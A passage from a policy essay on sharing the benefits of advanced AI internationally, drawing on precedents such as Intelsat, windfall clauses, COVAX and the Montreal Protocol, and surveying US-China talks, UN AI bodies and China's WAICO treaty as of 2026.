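Nuclear history also shows how sharing can undermine safety. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, and many developing countries complained that this broke the promise in Article IV. Researchers Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow later found that countries that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Some may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb, but helping them would be no safer.

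AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but somebody could copy a dangerous model onto a few hard drives. Inspectors would also have to work out what a data centre's chips were doing, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one can use the same equipment.

### A company that anyone can own

Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Members invested money, voted according to their stakes and paid to use the network. The United States began with a stake of about 61%, which fell as other countries used the satellites more. Forethought notes that the United States could have built the system alone, but gave up some control in exchange for the good publicity of an international organisation.

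Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States joined willingly, even though it led in satellite technology. But a satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so the United States gained directly from other countries taking part. That incentive is weaker for AI, because an American model works in California whether or not Kenya joins an international body. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival called Intersputnik.

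In 2025, Bostrom proposed a version for AI called Open Global Investment. Private companies would keep developing AGI under their host governments' safety rules, but people and governments anywhere could buy shares. Existing companies might accept this more readily than any other design because it changes so little. A foreign government with a large stake would also have less reason to start a rival project.

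The main problem is that shares cost money. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth, and the richest tenth own about three-quarters. If people bought shares in proportion to their wealth and the company paid out $3 trillion a year, the poorest half would get about $15 each and the richest tenth about $2,700 each. These payouts would not all be gain, because investors would have bought the shares at a price that already reflected much of the expected profit. Charities or governments could buy shares for poor people, but somebody would have to fund the purchases.

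### A promise to give away extreme profits

A windfall clause is a company's legally binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 and wanted companies to sign before anyone knew which would succeed. The expected cost of signing early is low because any one company is unlikely to earn that much.

The illustrative version works like income tax, with brackets set as shares of world output. A company would pay nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

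The sums that follow are a separate calculation, for a world economy of $120 trillion and a population of 8.2 billion. A company with profits of $3 trillion would owe

1% × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 20% × ($3 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $371 billion.

| Annual profit | Payment | Payment per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| $161 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.05 |
| $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | $1.30 |
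| $3 trillion | $371 billion | $45 |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | $750 |

A payment of $371 billion would be about 1.75 times what rich governments gave in foreign aid in 2024. If the trustees sent it only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $1.27 a day, which could transform their lives. But even the company earning $20 trillion could not fund anything like Musk's universal high income.

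Companies would also owe almost nothing under the clause until their profits exceeded any in history. The $161 billion in the table is what the oil company Saudi Aramco earned in 2022, a record at the time. If ten companies earned $300 billion each, instead of one earning $3 trillion, they would owe only $18 billion in total. A company that spent all its income on new data centres could report no profit and owe nothing. Strong competition could also keep profits low, though customers would then get much of the benefit through lower prices.

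Companies can change their promises as well. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit in a reorganisation in 2025 and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead. That stake could be worth more or less than the old arrangement, but OpenAI rewrote the terms before any windfall arrived. A binding windfall clause would need someone outside the company with the legal power to enforce it.

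### Vaccines that arrived late

International promises to share are hardest to keep when supplies are short. In 2020, international health organisations set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the world, with donors paying for 92 poorer countries and territories. They planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered about 900 million and did not get close to 2 billion until the end of 2023. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were giving out boosters.

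Rich governments signed contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had raised enough money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021 as infections surged at home. Many donated doses later arrived close to their expiry dates. The effort was still well worth making. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped to run COVAX, estimates that it prevented about 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries.

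If computing power ran short during a crisis, a government with data centres on its territory could serve its own hospitals and army first, whatever an international contract required, much as India put its own population first with vaccines. A sharing body would be better protected if it had paid for its share in advance and kept its computers in several countries. Access to knowledge is easier to protect than access to a continuing service, because an export ban cannot take back a drug recipe that a factory abroad already has.

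### Sharing as payment for safety limits

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons for sharing. The first is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should share in the benefits. The second is that many international agreements are exchanges, in which countries receive benefits in return for contributing something. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries that provide genetic material from plants and other organisms can claim part of what others earn from it.

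Countries without advanced AI have things to trade as well. They can refuse to host data centres that break the rules, and they can help to stop chip smuggling. A self-interested government would accept safety limits if

value of its share + value of the safety it gains by joining > cost of the limits.

Suppose a country could earn $20 billion a year by hosting data centres that ignore the limits. An international body offers it AI services worth $15 billion a year to join, and the country values the extra safety at $1 billion. It would refuse, because joining would be worth only $16 billion. It would accept $20 billion worth of services. But if it could buy $10 billion worth of those services on the open market without joining, the body would have to offer about $30 billion. These amounts are invented, but the problem is real. A benefit can persuade countries to join only if those that refuse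 can't easily get it.

An international body would find it hard to use the same benefits both to help people and to persuade governments to accept safety rules. A new malaria vaccine should go to every child who needs it, including children whose governments reject the rules. The body would therefore have to use something less urgent as an incentive, such as chips or early access to the strongest models.

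A related objection is that countries could free-ride. If most countries accept limits and a catastrophe becomes less likely, people in the countries that refused are safer too, so each government would prefer to let the others accept the limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, dealt with this by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Its members later created a fund that has given poorer countries more than $4 billion to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined. However, the substitutes were fairly cheap, and no government thought that giving up old refrigerants would make it lose a war.

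Sharing could also spread dangerous abilities. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a uranium company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded. He took its centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A joint AI laboratory would employ people from many countries with conflicting loyalties, and a stolen model would be far easier to move than a centrifuge. Sharing only API access or finished products would reduce this danger, but it would leave members less independent.

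The body itself could become dangerous if its laboratory had the world's only superintelligence, because the laboratory could then have more power than any government. Its staff might seize control of it, or the host country might send in soldiers. Members could spread the computers across several countries and require more than one government to approve important uses. This would make a takeover harder, but it would also make the laboratory slower to act in an emergency.

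Voting rules create another dilemma, because poor countries would be best protected if every state had one vote, but the leading states might then refuse to join. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, was meant to share the proceeds for the benefit of all humanity, but Forethought notes that it failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for companies that want to mine outside the authority's system. Intelsat, by contrast, got the United States to join by giving it most of the votes. An AI body would probably have to begin the same way and let other countries' share of the votes grow over time.

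### Whether the United States and China could agree

An international body can limit dangerous AI worldwide only if both the United States and China accept it, because each fears losing its lead or falling further behind. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in July 2026 that the two countries are more likely to agree than most people assume. He thinks they could eventually promise not to build superintelligence, though a quick deal on AI that improves itself may be harder.

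Ord's main argument is that sceptics imagine leaders who still find the danger abstract. Today people have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be so dangerous. If progress is gradual, leaders will later be able to see what the systems of that time do. Once they believe their own families and countries are in danger, ordinary self-preservation could persuade them.

He also thinks the alternative is worse than its supporters admit. Some Americans hope to build superintelligence first and use it to disarm or dominate China. If China saw that coming, it would have a strong reason to attack before the system was ready, which could lead to a nuclear war that even the country ahead in the race would not win.

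Ord believes people are too quick to dismiss verification, which most see as the main obstacle. During the Cold War, many people would have thought it hopeless to prove that a bomber fleet had shrunk, but American crews eventually cut bombers into pieces and left them in the open, where the Soviets could see them from above. Ord suggests that the two countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips, let inspectors visit data centres or use chips that report their location.

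Ord's case is strongest on motives. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each had thousands of missiles aimed at the other, so rivals can reach agreements without trusting each other. His case is weaker on timing. His median date for AI able to transform the world is 2038, which leaves time for leaders to learn from smaller disasters, but Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. International agreements can take longer than that. The ITER agreement took 21 years from the first talks between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the IAEA took three and a half years from Eisenhower's speech proposing it.

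An agreement on chips would also be harder than one on bombers. Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have brought into China, so matching cuts might not leave the two sides with the balance they expect. Better algorithms can also let the remaining chips do more. Inspectors would have to keep checking for as long as the agreement lasted.

Benefit sharing would play only a small part in such a deal. Both countries have strong AI companies, and each wants restraint from the other. Payments would matter more for countries that might otherwise host companies trying to escape the rules.

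The United States and China made a modest start in September 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The two sides did not fully agree on terminology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders accepted the term "super intelligence", but China's official statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

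In November, before the leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Exchanging warnings and test methods could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and build habits that a treaty would need, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

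### What existing bodies can distribute

The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The panel met for the first time in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. Panel co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, warned that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

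The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July. Its chairs reported that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and form of AI governance. The second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Its new chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek "common understandings" on priorities before a wider UN review that September. The panel can share knowledge and the Dialogue can help countries negotiate, but neither is responsible for distributing money, chips or medicines.

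China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closer. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to an analysis of the treaty by the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people and encouraging open-source development. WAICO deals only with civilian AI.

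Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments. Its council seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails. The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, which Magliveras considers risky. With three members, two would be enough to hold a meeting, and the organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

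China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to do so, which left the treaty two ratifications short of entering into force. WAICO could in principle distribute benefits, but it is too new to have a record of doing so.

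China's most concrete offer so far is Xi's pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN has 134 members, so an even split would give each country seven or eight places a year. That could help a small health ministry with no AI specialists, but it is far too few to spread AI's gains across a population.

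The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is also open to international oversight of AI within the UN. The United States is not open to such oversight. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that nothing justified pausing AI or restricting it through new global institutions, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026).

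The American alternative is a set of partnerships among free-market economies, which a State Department official presented in June as "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). These partnerships could bring chips and investment to American allies. A poor country with little to sell or invest would probably gain much less.

With the United States opposed, a MAGIC or an IAEA for AI has almost no chance of being created in the near term. Companies could adopt a windfall clause or open share ownership under existing national law, without a treaty. Sharing finished technologies would be easier still, because the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries can already provide about $100 billion over three years and Gavi already buys vaccines in bulk. If AI helped to produce a better malaria vaccine or a cheaper water plant, these organisations could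 pay for it without waiting for a new AI agency.
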